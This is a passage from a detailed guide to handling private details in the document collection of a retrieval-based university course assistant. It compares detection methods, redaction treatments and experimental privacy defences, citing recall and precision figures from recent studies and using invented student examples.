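Many public facts, however, are hard to find, such as an address on page 14 of old council minutes. Scattered facts like these stay private in practice because finding them takes effort, which an assistant removes. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in 1989, when it let the government withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists, although the separate entries could be public in courthouses and police stations.

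Nissenbaum reaches a similar conclusion from her five parameters. Paper court records went to people who visited the courthouse, while the same records online go to anyone, so "public is public" overlooks a change in how the information flows. The Epstein survivors make a related complaint about Google. Under the GDPR, how information became public also matters. The ban on processing special categories of data is relaxed for facts that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception would not cover an illness that a council mentioned in its minutes.

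Obscurity also makes facts harder to combine. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party reveals that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest later mentions that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark alone exposes the guest. An assistant may retrieve two such facts at once. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that the model may also link a stored fact with something from its training, with no sign of this in the answer.

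Practical obscurity is a matter of degree, with no fixed threshold. The operator can ask whether a user who knew nothing of a fact could have come across it in a few minutes. If not, there should be a positive reason to include it.

### When removal does damage

Removing too much is also a mistake. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that incomplete documents lead to wrong answers, and Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means stopping the flow of information. She explicitly distinguishes privacy from data minimisation, which is a legal duty in Europe. Her view and that duty conflict less in practice than they seem to, because the GDPR limits data to what a purpose requires, and a useful purpose can require a great deal.

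Deleting every chunk that contains a name is a crude rule that removes useful material and can still miss private details. Suppose 2,000 of the example assistant's 10,000 chunks contain somebody's name, usually a scientist's or an author's, and 150 of the 200 private details are in those chunks. The rule would remove those 150 details but leave the other 50 in place. It would also remove 1,850 harmless chunks, including the ones the assistant needs to tell students who derived an equation.

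Removing names can do more harm in a public body's records. Council minutes without names may not show which councillor voted for a contract or which company won it. An official might also cite privacy to hide an embarrassing finding. The original record still exists after a passage is removed from the assistant, but people who rely on the assistant may conclude that the information doesn't exist. The operator can reduce this harm by having the assistant link to the official record and state that its own copy is incomplete.

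When reviewers cannot agree, the operator should usually remove the detail first, because the operator can restore it if users need it but cannot undo a disclosure. Safety information is an exception, because a missing emergency number could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

### Keep, generalise, remove or restrict

The operator can now choose between four outcomes for each item. One is restricting, which means keeping a detail but letting only some users retrieve it. This suits information that one group needs and another should not see. Someone has to decide who belongs to which group, and operators may be tempted to leave this to a language model.

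In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut of having models label documents. They invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, including patients, doctors, nurses and billing staff, and wrote down who should have access to what. They then asked six models to label the documents. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86 per cent of documents, but in the worst case they reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair, since a document doesn't always show which staff a clinic wants to give access to it. They also measured consistency, which avoids this problem. When they repeated an identical request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings.

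Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe a document but accountable people should decide who may receive it. They also count blocking a permitted reader as a failure. An operator can divide the work the same way for all four outcomes, with software suggesting what a passage contains and a named person deciding.

| Outcome | When to choose it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The assistant needs the detail, and the person shared it on terms that include these users | Office hours, the author of a cited paper, a councillor's vote |
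| Generalise | The assistant needs the fact but not the person's identity | "A student asked" instead of Priya's name, a pupil with a stammer at an unnamed school |
| Remove | The passage works without the detail, or the users should not have it | Maria's operation, the lecturer's chemotherapy, the holders of a need-based grant |
| Restrict | Some users need the detail and others should not see it | Exam arrangements for disabled students, which only the invigilators need |

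## Finding private details in the documents

An operator who has decided what may stay in the collection then has to find everything else. It makes sense to start with the cheapest method and work up: pattern rules, trained name recognisers, language models that follow a written policy, and human reading. To compare what each one catches, take this invented passage from a lecture transcript in the example assistant:

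> Gibbs energy is the one we want at constant pressure. Yes, shivawn? No, that's fine, hand it in on Monday, I know your dad's back in hospital with his heart. If I'm not in the office, ring me on 07700 900142. Right, so R is 8.314462618 and we multiply by T.

The lecture transcript contains the lecturer's private phone number, the name of a student, Siobhan, and news of her father's illness. The speech-recognition software misspelled Siobhan's name, and the remark about the illness includes no name or number. The name Gibbs and the gas constant R should stay in the transcript.

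Recall and precision measure how well a method works. Recall is the share of private details in the documents that the method finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are private. Low recall leaves private details in the collection, while low precision wastes reviewers' time, or damages the teaching material if software deletes whatever it flags.

### Pattern rules and checksums

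A pattern rule describes what a piece of text looks like. A rule for British mobile numbers might match 07 followed by nine more digits, with or without spaces. Such rules cost nothing to run and can check the whole collection in seconds. In the passage, this rule finds only the phone number, and it would miss the number if the software had written the digits as words, such as "oh double seven".

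A looser rule that flags any ten digits in a row would also flag the gas constant. For some kinds of number, a checksum can rule out such mistakes. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others. To check the number, the software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and adds up all the resulting digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. For example, 1826 passes because 6 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 20, while 1827 gives 21 and fails. Only about one random number in ten passes, so the check removes most false alarms. Phone numbers have no checksum, so a rule for them must rely on their form and nearby words such as "ring".

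Much of the evidence on educational text comes from CRAPII, a collection of 22,688 student essays from an online design course. Holmes, Wang and colleagues released it in 2024, in *The Cleaned Repository of Annotated Personally Identifiable Information*, after people had marked the identifiers and replaced them with invented ones. About 31 per cent of the essays contained at least one identifier. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used these essays to test Presidio, a free Microsoft toolkit that includes many pattern rules. Presidio found 61 of 62 email addresses with ten false alarms, and eight of nine phone numbers with 37 false alarms. It also raised more than 2,200 false alarms for personal web addresses, partly because a missing space between sentences ("menu.Keep") can look like a web address.

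Mathematics causes far more false alarms. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) ran Presidio on 1,000 tutoring sessions. It wrongly flagged 344 items as driving licence numbers and 3,386 as dates, although the sessions contained only three dates. The operator of a chatbot for a thermodynamics course should turn off the rules for any kind of number that the course materials are unlikely to contain.

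Searching for the names on the class list misses many names, even in typed text, because students use nicknames and make spelling mistakes. *De-Identifying Student Personally Identifying Information with GPT-4*, by Singhal, Zambrano and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which this kind of search found only 52 per cent of the names in online discussions, though 88 per cent of what it flagged was correct. A search that allows one or two wrong letters finds more, but it would still miss "shivawn" for "Siobhan".

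### Trained name recognisers

A name recogniser is a model trained on texts in which people have marked the names. It uses each word's spelling, capital letters and surrounding words, so it can flag a name that isn't on any list. Presidio combines its rules with a recogniser from spaCy, a free software library, and runs on the operator's own computer, so no text has to leave the university.

In the passage, Presidio's rules should find the phone number. Its name recogniser would probably flag Gibbs but could easily miss "shivawn", because small differences in how text is written can change its results. Zhou and colleagues give simulated examples in which it finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not when the comma is removed. It is unlikely to flag the father's illness, because "dad" and "hospital" are not names.

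On the CRAPII essays, Presidio's recall was 71 per cent with one spaCy model and 84 per cent with a more advanced one. Its precision was only 15 and 21 per cent, so even with the better model about four in five of its flags were wrong. Its false positives included Jesus Christ, Mary and Joseph in an essay about storytelling.

Recognisers trained on student writing do much better. The team behind CRAPII helped organise a contest to build them. *Scrubbing Personally Identifiable Information From Large-Scale Datasets* (King and Holmes, 2024) reports that the contest attracted over 2,000 teams between January and April 2024. The winners' code, which bogoconic1 published as *Kaggle PII Data Detection Competition*, combines five recognisers. The winners trained one of these on essays with swapped names to make it rely less on particular names. The contest results site clist.by lists a score of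 0.97 out of 1 for fifth place. The score gave recall much more weight than precision, so it does not show how many false alarms the entry raised.

Anyone can use the leading entries' code for free, but the recognisers were trained on essays from one course. Lecture transcripts look quite different, so an operator can't assume the recognisers would do as well on them.

### Language models with a written policy

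A large language model can apply the operator's own rule if the rule is in the prompt. For the example assistant, the policy might read:

> Flag anything about the health, family, marks, money or private contact details of a student or member of staff. Flag students' names, even if misspelled or in lower case. Do not flag scientists, authors, or teaching staff in their official role. If in doubt, flag it. Quote the exact words and give a reason.

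With this policy, a capable model should flag all three details but not Gibbs. It can tell from "Yes, shivawn?" that the lecturer is speaking to someone, and the policy mentions health and family. Neither of the first two methods could have found the illness.

Asking the model to quote private details is safer than asking it for a cleaned copy. When Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4 remove identifiers from student posts, it also corrected grammar and changed other words, sometimes even after they told it not to. If the model only quotes, simple software can check that each quotation appears in the chunk.

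A 2024 experiment used 3,505 forum posts from nine online courses. GPT-4 found 96 per cent of the words that needed removing, but only 53 per cent of the words it removed were identifiers. That share was 74 per cent in a design course and 16 per cent in a poetry course, where the model deleted a mention of the painter Jackson Pollock. In a mythology course, it deleted a mention of a Cyclops. Models also miss identifiers. In an example from *PRvL* (2025), a model removed the date from "Here's what Jordan emailed on the 22nd" but left the name.

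Changing the wording of the policy can improve or worsen the results. When Singhal and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore public figures, both recall and precision fell. In *Redact or Keep?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on maths tutoring dialogues and added a note that people in word problems, such as a Jordan with 15 apples, are fictional. On a difficult set of dialogues, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 0.68 to 0.89. An operator should therefore test each change to the policy on a few dozen chunks with known answers.

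Text length also affects how many identifiers a model finds. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked a small model to find identifiers in whole dialogues, its average recall was 54 per cent on dialogues under 2,000 characters and 11 per cent on those over 20,000. A full lecture transcript is longer still, so the operator should submit it in pieces, with a few lines of context on either side of each.

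In their most accurate system, two small recognisers flagged anything that might identify someone, and a language model then used the context to decide whether to remove each flagged phrase. Rules handled email addresses and similar details. The system ran on a single powerful laptop and took about 11 seconds per dialogue, so the example assistant's collection, at 200 tokens a chunk, might take about two hours. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) describes a similar division of work for accident reports.

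This design has a serious gap for incidental private details. The language model receives only phrases that a recogniser has flagged, and a recogniser trained on names and numbers won't flag "your dad's back in hospital with his heart". An operator who adopts it should also have a language model check every chunk for details about health, family and the other subjects in the policy.

Checking the collection's 2 million tokens would cost little. At the average costs that Ji and colleagues report, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could do it for about 80 cents, and Microsoft's Azure AI Language service for about 10 dollars. GPT-4 would have cost about 180 dollars at its 2024 price if it had copied out the whole text. But using an outside service means sending it the private details, as *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out, so the operator needs either a service that the institution has approved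 for student data or a model on its own computers.

### Human reading

A person who reads the passage attentively will notice all three details, and may also know that "shivawn" is Siobhan and that the number is the lecturer's own, not the department's. But staying attentive is difficult, since reading 10,000 chunks of 200 tokens takes about 83 hours at about half a minute each.

People also miss private details. In the study by Singhal and colleagues, two trained students removed identifiers from the forum posts, and an editor with about 20 years' experience checked their work. They removed about 2,100 words, but a comparison with GPT-4's results revealed another 45 that they should have removed. One was in the sentence "You're so right about the technology factor, Laura." The true number may be higher, because the comparison could not reveal words that GPT-4 had also missed.

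Readers also disagree. Two people marked each CRAPII essay independently, and their agreement was 83 per cent before a third person settled the differences. Some disagreements were only about whether to include a comma or an article, but it is still risky to treat one reader's marks as the truth.

Reading a small sample early can improve cheaper methods such as pattern rules. In *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), researchers read 12 conversations from each topic of an AI course in which students used ChatGPT. Most of the identifiers were in error messages that students had pasted in, which can include the name of a folder or a GitHub account. A pattern rule can then search the whole collection for identifiers like these.

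### Recall and precision in 2025 and 2026

The table compares results on educational text, with the 2024 result for GPT-4 as a starting point.

| Method | Text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a written instruction (Singhal and colleagues, 2024) | Forum posts | 96% | 53% |
| Presidio, better spaCy model (Ji and colleagues, 2025) | CRAPII essays | 84% | 21% |
| Azure AI Language (Ji and colleagues, 2025) | CRAPII essays | 92% | 25% |
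| GPT-4o-mini with three examples (Ji and colleagues, 2025) | CRAPII essays | 78% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini after extra training (Ji and colleagues, 2025) | CRAPII essays | 96% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which messages were mathematical (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) | Maths tutoring | 76% | 89% |
| Recognisers, rules and a language model (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) | Maths tutoring, two platforms | 98% on both | 93% and 95% |

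The best systems now find about 98 per cent of identifiers with few false alarms, a large improvement in precision since 2024. But the rows aren't strictly comparable. Ji and colleagues counted a find only if it matched the marked words exactly, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues accepted any overlap. Zhou and colleagues had no access to the original names, so a language model marked many of the answers and people checked a sample.

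A newer or larger model is not enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested six models with a basic instruction. The models' recall was between 58 and 77 per cent, no better than Presidio's, though their precision was higher. Even Gemini 3 Pro found only 59 per cent of identifiers in passages full of mathematics, compared with 82 per cent in ordinary conversation, and a stray remark in a thermodynamics lecture is likely to be in a mathematical passage.

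The system with 98 per cent recall was trained on about 1,100 hand-marked dialogues. Few operators have anything similar, but fewer may be enough. When Ji and colleagues moved their trained GPT-4o-mini from essays to chats between teachers and language students, its recall fell from 96 to 79 per cent. After further training on ten marked chats, it rose to 99 per cent. The researchers had inserted substitute names in those chats, and real names may be messier.

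Results outside education are similar. NVIDIA's *Nemotron PII* reports 92 per cent recall and an F1 score of 64 per cent for GLiNER-PII, a free detector, which together imply that about half of what it flags is personal information. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program that gives a language model written rules for removing names and mentions of race from police reports. They counted a report as a failure if any such detail remained, and 3.3 per cent failed. Correcting mistakes they found during testing had cut the failure rate by nearly 80 per cent, so it is worth testing a policy before relying on it.

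There is less evidence on speech transcripts, and none of the tests above used recorded lectures. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) had synthetic voices read invented dialogues in 11 languages, then transcribed the audio with speech-recognition software. When they automatically matched the private details in the written dialogues to the transcripts, 7 per cent of the matches were too uncertain to accept without a check, and 14 to 15 per cent were for Hindi and Arabic. The speech-recognition software had presumably altered many of these details, and recordings from a real lecture hall have more noise than synthetic speech.

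Detection accuracy also varies by language. Roller and colleagues trained one recogniser on all 11 languages, and its F1 score on the invented dialogues was 95 per cent for English, 94 for German, 90 for Turkish, 88 for Hindi and 83 for Arabic. An operator with an Arabic collection should therefore expect more misses or false alarms than the English results suggest, and plan for more human review.

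Even in English, detection tools can miss names from some regions more often than others. Ji and colleagues grouped the names in the essays by the region where the surname is common. Presidio found 91 per cent of names from the Americas, 90 per cent from Europe, 86 per cent from Asia and 76 per cent from Africa. A student with an African name was therefore more than two and a half times as likely to stay exposed as one with a name from the Americas. The trained GPT-4o-mini found 97 to 98 per cent in every group, so operators can avoid most of this gap. They can test their own method by putting names from the class list into copies of a few sentences and seeing which ones it misses.

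These figures mostly describe how well software finds names. In the tutoring dialogues that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used, 97 per cent of the messages with an identifier contained a name. A system could score 100 per cent on this test and still leave in every remark about illness. Roller and colleagues use broader categories that include family relations, so their recogniser might flag the word "dad" and lead a reviewer to the right sentence. None of these studies measured recall for private remarks without an identifier, and an operator should assume that it is lower.

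### False alarms and reviewers' time

Private details are rare in most collections, so even a good method can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In the example assistant, 200 of the 10,000 chunks contain a private detail and 9,800 are clean. Suppose a method has 95 per cent recall and raises a false alarm on 3 per cent of clean chunks. It finds 190 of the 200 affected chunks but also raises 294 false alarms (0.03 × 9,800), so its precision is 190 / (190 + 294), or 39 per cent.

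| Affected chunks | False alarm rate | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 190 | 10 | 294 | 39% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 10 | 98 | 66% |
| 20 | 3% | 19 | 1 | 299 | 6% |

Reviewers have to read 484 chunks in context and decide on each one. At a minute each, that takes about eight hours, including five spent on false alarms, but reading everything would take 83 hours. A greater danger than the lost time is that reviewers get bored or tired and start dismissing alarms without reading them, because three in five are false. The software can help by highlighting the suspicious words and grouping similar alarms, so that a reviewer can go through 40 mentions of Gibbs in a row. Approving the name for the whole collection would be quicker, but would also let through the name of a student called Gibbs.

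As the last row of the table shows, an operator can't assume that a published precision figure will hold for their own documents. On one tutoring platform that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used, 93 of the 100 test dialogues contained identifiers. The same system would have lower precision on a collection where identifiers are rare, even if it made no more mistakes per page. The false alarm rate on clean text is a better guide, and an operator can estimate it by running the method on a few hundred chunks that someone has read.

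Finding out how much a method missed is harder. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random chunks from the 9,516 that the method didn't flag, which takes two and a half hours. If ten of the 9,516 contain a private detail, she has only a 27 per cent chance of finding any. If a poor method has missed 100, her chance is about 96 per cent. A sample of this size can therefore show that a method is poor, but not that it is good. To have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, she would need to read a quarter of the unflagged chunks, which would take about 20 hours. Finding out how the ten missed chunks affect the answers students get requires testing the finished assistant.

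### Identification by inference

A person can still be identifiable after every name and number is removed, as in "the student in the Tuesday group who missed the third quiz". Holmes and colleagues separate direct identifiers, such as an email address, from indirect ones, such as age, nationality or employer, which identify someone only in combination. They note that the US Department of Education counts information as identifying if it could reveal who a student is "alone or in combination", and that removing a fixed list of identifiers therefore falls short of full anonymity.

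A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose an anonymous student in the transcripts is in the Thursday lab group, comes to class by ferry, and is retaking the course. In the class of 43, 11 students are in that group, 4 take the ferry and 5 are retaking. If these facts are unrelated, the chance that any other given student fits all three is 11/43 × 4/43 × 5/43, or about 0.28 per cent. The chance that none of the other 42 fits is 0.9972⁴², or about 89 per cent, so anyone who knows the class can probably name her.

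The number of people who fit the description depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader doesn't know which course she takes, about 55 other students would fit in a university of 20,000 with the same proportions. Facts can also be related. If the ferry arrives too late for every lab group except Thursday's, a reader who knows she takes the ferry can already work out her group, so being told the group adds nothing.

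The passage about Siobhan has the same weakness. After the operator deletes "shivawn" and the phone number, the transcript still shows that a student with a father in hospital was given until Monday to hand in her work. If a forum thread mentions that only one person got an extension that week, a classmate who knows who it was learns from the transcript that her father was in hospital.

Detection software is poorly suited to this problem because it judges one phrase or chunk at a time, and the facts may be in different documents written months apart. Research collections offer little help. Roller and colleagues only partly covered indirect identifiers because people find it hard to mark them consistently. A student's writing style can also help identify them, and *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting forum posts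 to make it less recognizable.

Walia and colleagues tested whether redacted police reports still revealed a trait, the arrested person's race, rather than the person's identity. They first removed everything that a Californian law requires, including names and explicit mentions of race, and measured how well a model could still predict race. Also removing locations and further physical descriptions, such as hairstyles, eliminated 43 per cent of the remaining predictive signal. Details that nobody had listed as identifiers therefore revealed a good deal about race, and more than half of the signal remained after they were removed.

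After the other checks, an operator can test whether the remaining details still identify a student. A language model can list every fact about unnamed students, across all the chunks from one term, and group the facts that seem to concern the same person. Someone who was there at the time and knows the class, such as a teaching assistant, then reads the groups and tries to name the students. A stranger would see nothing remarkable about a student who comes by ferry. If the teaching assistant can name a student, the operator has to change the facts so that they no longer identify that student, usually by removing the most unusual one.

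## Removing details or restricting who can retrieve them

Once a reviewer has confirmed a private detail and decided what should happen to it, somebody has to change the text or limit who can reach it. Take this invented forum post from the example assistant:

> It's Daniel Okafor from the Tuesday group. I missed lab 3 because I was on dialysis, so I'm using Chloe's readings. For CO2 at 2 bar and 25 °C I get a fugacity coefficient of 0.89, but the answer sheet gives 0.99. I put T = 25 in the formula. What's wrong?

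A tutor replied that the formula needs the temperature in kelvin, so Daniel should use 298. The exchange is worth keeping because other students will make the same mistake.

### Six treatments of one post

| Treatment | What the post becomes | What a student can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the document | Nothing | Nothing about Daniel, but nothing about kelvin either |
| Cut the passage | "For CO2 at 2 bar and 25 °C I get a fugacity coefficient of 0.89..." | The whole lesson |
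| Mask | "It's NAME from GROUP. I missed lab 3 because I was HEALTH, so I'm using NAME's readings. For CO2..." | The lesson, and that somebody missed lab 3 for health reasons |
| Replace with a consistent pseudonym | "It's Peter Lund from the Tuesday group. I missed lab 3 because I was on dialysis, so I'm using Ruth's readings. For CO2..." | The lesson, and that someone in the Tuesday group was on dialysis |
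| Generalise | "I missed a lab, so I'm using another student's readings. For CO2..." | The lesson, and that somebody once missed a lab |
| Rewrite as synthetic text | "A student calculates 0.89 for the fugacity coefficient of CO2 at 2 bar and 25 °C, but the correct value is 0.99. What went wrong?" | The lesson, if the model copied the numbers correctly |

Cutting the private sentences works best here because they are separate from the chemistry. The reviewer also has to check the tutor's reply, which may address Daniel by name. Cutting works less well when one sentence contains both, as it would if Daniel had asked why waste crosses the membrane in his own dialysis machine. The reviewer could then change "my dialysis machine" to "a dialysis machine" and keep the question.

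Masks show that something was removed and what kind of detail it was. A reader who remembers who missed lab 3 can still identify the masked student. Pseudonyms make a long thread easier to follow because each student keeps the same false name throughout. But if "Peter Lund" replaces Daniel in every thread, a reader can collect everything Daniel wrote about himself. Using a new false name in each thread limits this. The operator should also check that no real student has the false name, and store the list matching real names to false ones outside the collection.

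Software that treats every detected detail alike can ruin a text. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old man who asks a doctor whether any of three named products would help him and his wife conceive. One program replaced every detail with a general term, so that he asked about "a medication / a medication / a medication". A second program, which adds random changes, changed the doctor's recommendation from folic acid to "Witness". A paraphrase left out the man's question but still included his age.

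Zhu and colleagues' own method hides a detail only if doing so makes the whole passage much less revealing and has little effect on its meaning or ease of search. In the example, it replaced the man's age and sex but kept the products. With one embedding model, 72 per cent of medical questions still brought up the same first document after this treatment. The figure was 43 per cent when the software replaced every detail and 16 per cent after paraphrasing.

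The selective method only partly protected against an extraction attack, lowering the leakage rate from 23 to 17 per cent on the medical dialogues and from 63 to 33 per cent on the Enron emails. Paraphrasing lowered the rate on the emails further, to 26 per cent, but made the answers much worse. Their ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording with the correct answers, fell from 0.69 to 0.12 with paraphrasing, compared with 0.45 for the selective method. Zhu and colleagues give no leakage rate for replacing everything, so their results don't show how much less protection the selective method provides.

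### Before chunking, at retrieval, or on the answer

Software can apply these treatments to the documents before it cuts them into chunks, to the chunks a search retrieves, or to the finished answer. Treating the text later keeps more of the original available but leaves private details in more places.

| Where the software treats the text | Where the private detail remains |
|---|---|
| Before chunking | The original files, their backups, and any page that a source link opens |
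| At retrieval | All of those, and the index |
| On the finished answer | All of those, the prompt, any stored copy of it, and the servers of the company that runs the model |

A reviewer who works before chunking sees the whole document, so a badly placed chunk boundary cannot separate a name from a diagnosis. One edit also removes a remark that overlapping chunks would otherwise repeat. In their review, Bodea and colleagues warn that early anonymisation may make the embeddings, search and answers worse. This is a real danger when software deletes names throughout a collection, but a smaller one for incidental details. Deleting the dialysis sentence from Daniel's post might even improve the search, since the rest of the post is about fugacity.

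Treating text at retrieval suits a collection that staff need in full and students need in part. The review describes this stage as the last defence before the text reaches the model. However, the work has to be repeated for every question. At ten chunks per question, the example assistant would have to treat 20,000 chunks a term, twice the number in its collection, and nobody could check the results before students read them.

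Removing private details from the finished answer is the easiest method to add to an existing assistant. Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the operator has to hold the text back until the software has checked it. If the assistant also displays the passages it retrieved, the software must remove private details from those too.

Source links can expose details that were removed or restricted at any of these points. A student can read a clean answer about kelvin, then click its source link and open the forum thread that mentions Daniel's dialysis. With a lecture, the link may start the recording at the sentence a reviewer cut from the transcript. The operator can link to a treated copy, give only a title and date, or make sure the linked site checks each reader's access rights. Opening a few dozen links from an ordinary student account will show whether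 the chosen fix works.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared the first and last of these points on 800 news articles, Enron emails and court cases. Presidio found the personal details, and the researchers deleted them, replaced them with labels, or had a model invent substitutes. They asked GPT-4o-mini to summarise each document and, separately, to list the personal information in it. The model then scored from 0 to 100 how much of the listed information came from the original. These are the results for the emails:

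| Treatment | Leakage, documents treated | Leakage, answers treated | ROUGE-L, documents treated | ROUGE-L, answers treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 31 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Labels | 48 | 43 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Invented substitutes | 30 | 18 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

ROUGE-L here measures how closely the wording of each summary matches that of the summary from the untreated document. This favours treating the answer rather than the document, because a treated answer is the original answer with a few words missing, while a summary of a treated document may be just as good but worded differently. The gap was much smaller on a measure of similar meaning, where deletion scored 0.79 for treated documents and 0.84 for treated answers.

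The point that leaked less depended on the treatment. In all three collections, deletion leaked more when the researchers applied it to the answers, while invented substitutes leaked less when applied there. The high scores for labels may be partly an artefact, because the scoring instructions told the model to count placeholders.

The experiment can't settle the choice for a course assistant. It asked a model to list personal data, which is neither an ordinary question nor an attack. The researchers also limited each search to one document, so they did not measure whether treatment makes the right document harder to find. The leakage scores cover only what the user sees, so they miss private details that remain in the index when only the answer is treated. An operator has little reason to leave a confirmed private detail in the documents, so treating them first is the safer choice. Checking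 the answers as well may catch some of what the reviewers missed, but how much it would add is unknown because Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that combined protections at several points.

### Experimental defences

Some researchers try to protect a collection without first finding each private detail. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model newly written text in place of every document. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) adds random noise while the model chooses its words. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the answers. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) alters the embeddings so that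 the search fetches somewhat different chunks.

| Defence | Leakage, without and with the defence | Answer quality, without and with the defence | Test of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic replacement | 167 and 0 personal details | ROUGE-L of 0.032 and 0.032 on one set of questions, 0.032 and 0.027 on another | Extraction attacks |
| Privacy-aware decoding | 4 to 52 per cent fewer answers with copied text | Fluency only | Extraction attacks |
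| Differential privacy | Attack score of about 0.6 and 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing | Usually better than answering without documents | Membership inference, an attack that asks whether a known document is in the collection |
| Random projection, larger model | 21 and 2 per cent | F1 of 97 and 95 | Extraction attacks, and a smaller test of membership inference |
| Random projection, smaller model | 38 and 2 per cent | F1 of 97 and 67 | Extraction attacks |

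None of the four papers tests accidental disclosure. The researchers asked ordinary questions to measure answer quality, but did not count how often the answers included private remarks nobody had asked for.

**Synthetic replacement** might help with such remarks. A model first identifies the kinds of information that matter in a collection, such as symptoms and treatments in medical dialogues. It then extracts that information from each document and uses it to write a new text. A second model compares the new text with the original and flags privacy problems, and the first model rewrites the text until none are left. In Daniel's case, the essential information would be the quantities, the mistake and the correction, so his illness should drop out at the first step.

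Simple paraphrasing did much worse. An attacker could still get 28 of the 167 details, and in one test on medical dialogues paraphrasing raised the number from 7 to 17. Tests on those dialogues could hardly have revealed a loss in answer quality, because even the original documents barely improved the answers (ROUGE-L was 0.079 with them and 0.077 without). Zeng and colleagues search the original documents and then pass the synthetic version to the model. An operator who copies this design still has the originals in the system, where a security fault could expose them.

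**Privacy-aware decoding** adds random noise to the scores a model gives every possible next token, with more noise when the model is unsure. The model normally favours the highest-scoring token, so the noise makes it less likely to continue a copied passage. Results ranged from a 52 per cent reduction on medical dialogues to 4 per cent on the Enron emails with one model.

Wang and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model, so a fluent answer can score well and still be wrong. In their example, the stored dialogue describes a patient whose doctors advised against spinal surgery, but the protected answer says that surgery can correct the condition. The strongest noise stopped copying completely but made the text unusable. Noise that can change names can also change technical details, such as a fugacity coefficient. An operator who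 rents a model from another company also usually cannot alter the scores it uses to choose words.

**Differential privacy** is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one document changes the probability of any possible set of answers only within a fixed limit. For every set of answers S,

P(S with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance, which Wu and colleagues set to zero. With ε = 0.1, the document can raise the probability of an answer by at most about a tenth, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether the document exists. Wu and colleagues got useful answers at ε = 10, where the document can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely. In one attack on one collection, their attacker did no better than guessing, but the guarantee would allow far more leakage.

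The budget also has to last for many questions. If every answer uses 10, the simplest calculation gives a total of 20,000 for the example assistant's term. Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving each document its own budget and no longer retrieving the document once that budget is used up. In their main experiments, each document could be used for only one question. At that limit, a chunk on a popular subject, which the search fetches for 0.5 per cent of questions, would have a 50 per cent chance of being unavailable after about 140 questions. Only about 14 per cent of chunks on average subjects, which are fetched for 0.1 per cent of questions, would still be available at the end of the term. A course assistant has to give the same definition of fugacity to many students, so it would soon lose the documents it needs most.

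Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, points out two further limits. The guarantee applies to each document separately, so it weakens as a person appears in more documents. For a patient with twenty records, a budget of 10 becomes 200 under the general rule. The guarantee also covers only the answers, so if the assistant shows users the original passages it fetched, those documents are no longer protected at all, whatever the budget. Speed is another obstacle. Yao and colleagues timed an earlier differentially private system at 259 seconds per answer, compared with 8 for an ordinary one.

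**Random projection** takes much less computation. The software shortens every embedding by multiplying it by the same large table of random numbers, and does the same to the embedding of each question. Texts that were close together stay roughly close, but their ranking by closeness to a question may change, so an attacker's question may no longer retrieve the chunk it was aimed at. On the Enron emails, the number of leaked items fell from 217 to 3.

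The method leaves the text of the chunks unchanged, so a good search should still fetch the chunk that explains fugacity and mentions Maria's operation. The model is then as likely as before to repeat the remark. Yao and colleagues also describe an answer that gave false birth dates for two film directors. They suggest that an attacker might mistake these for the real dates, but a student might too.

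### Access rights, instructions and answer filters

Some assistants need personal data. A personnel officer may need to ask how much leave a colleague has left, and a support worker may need a customer's delivery address. Removing such details would make the assistant useless for these tasks, so the operator has to restrict who can retrieve them. Access controls also help where screening was meant to remove all personal data, because screening rarely catches everything.

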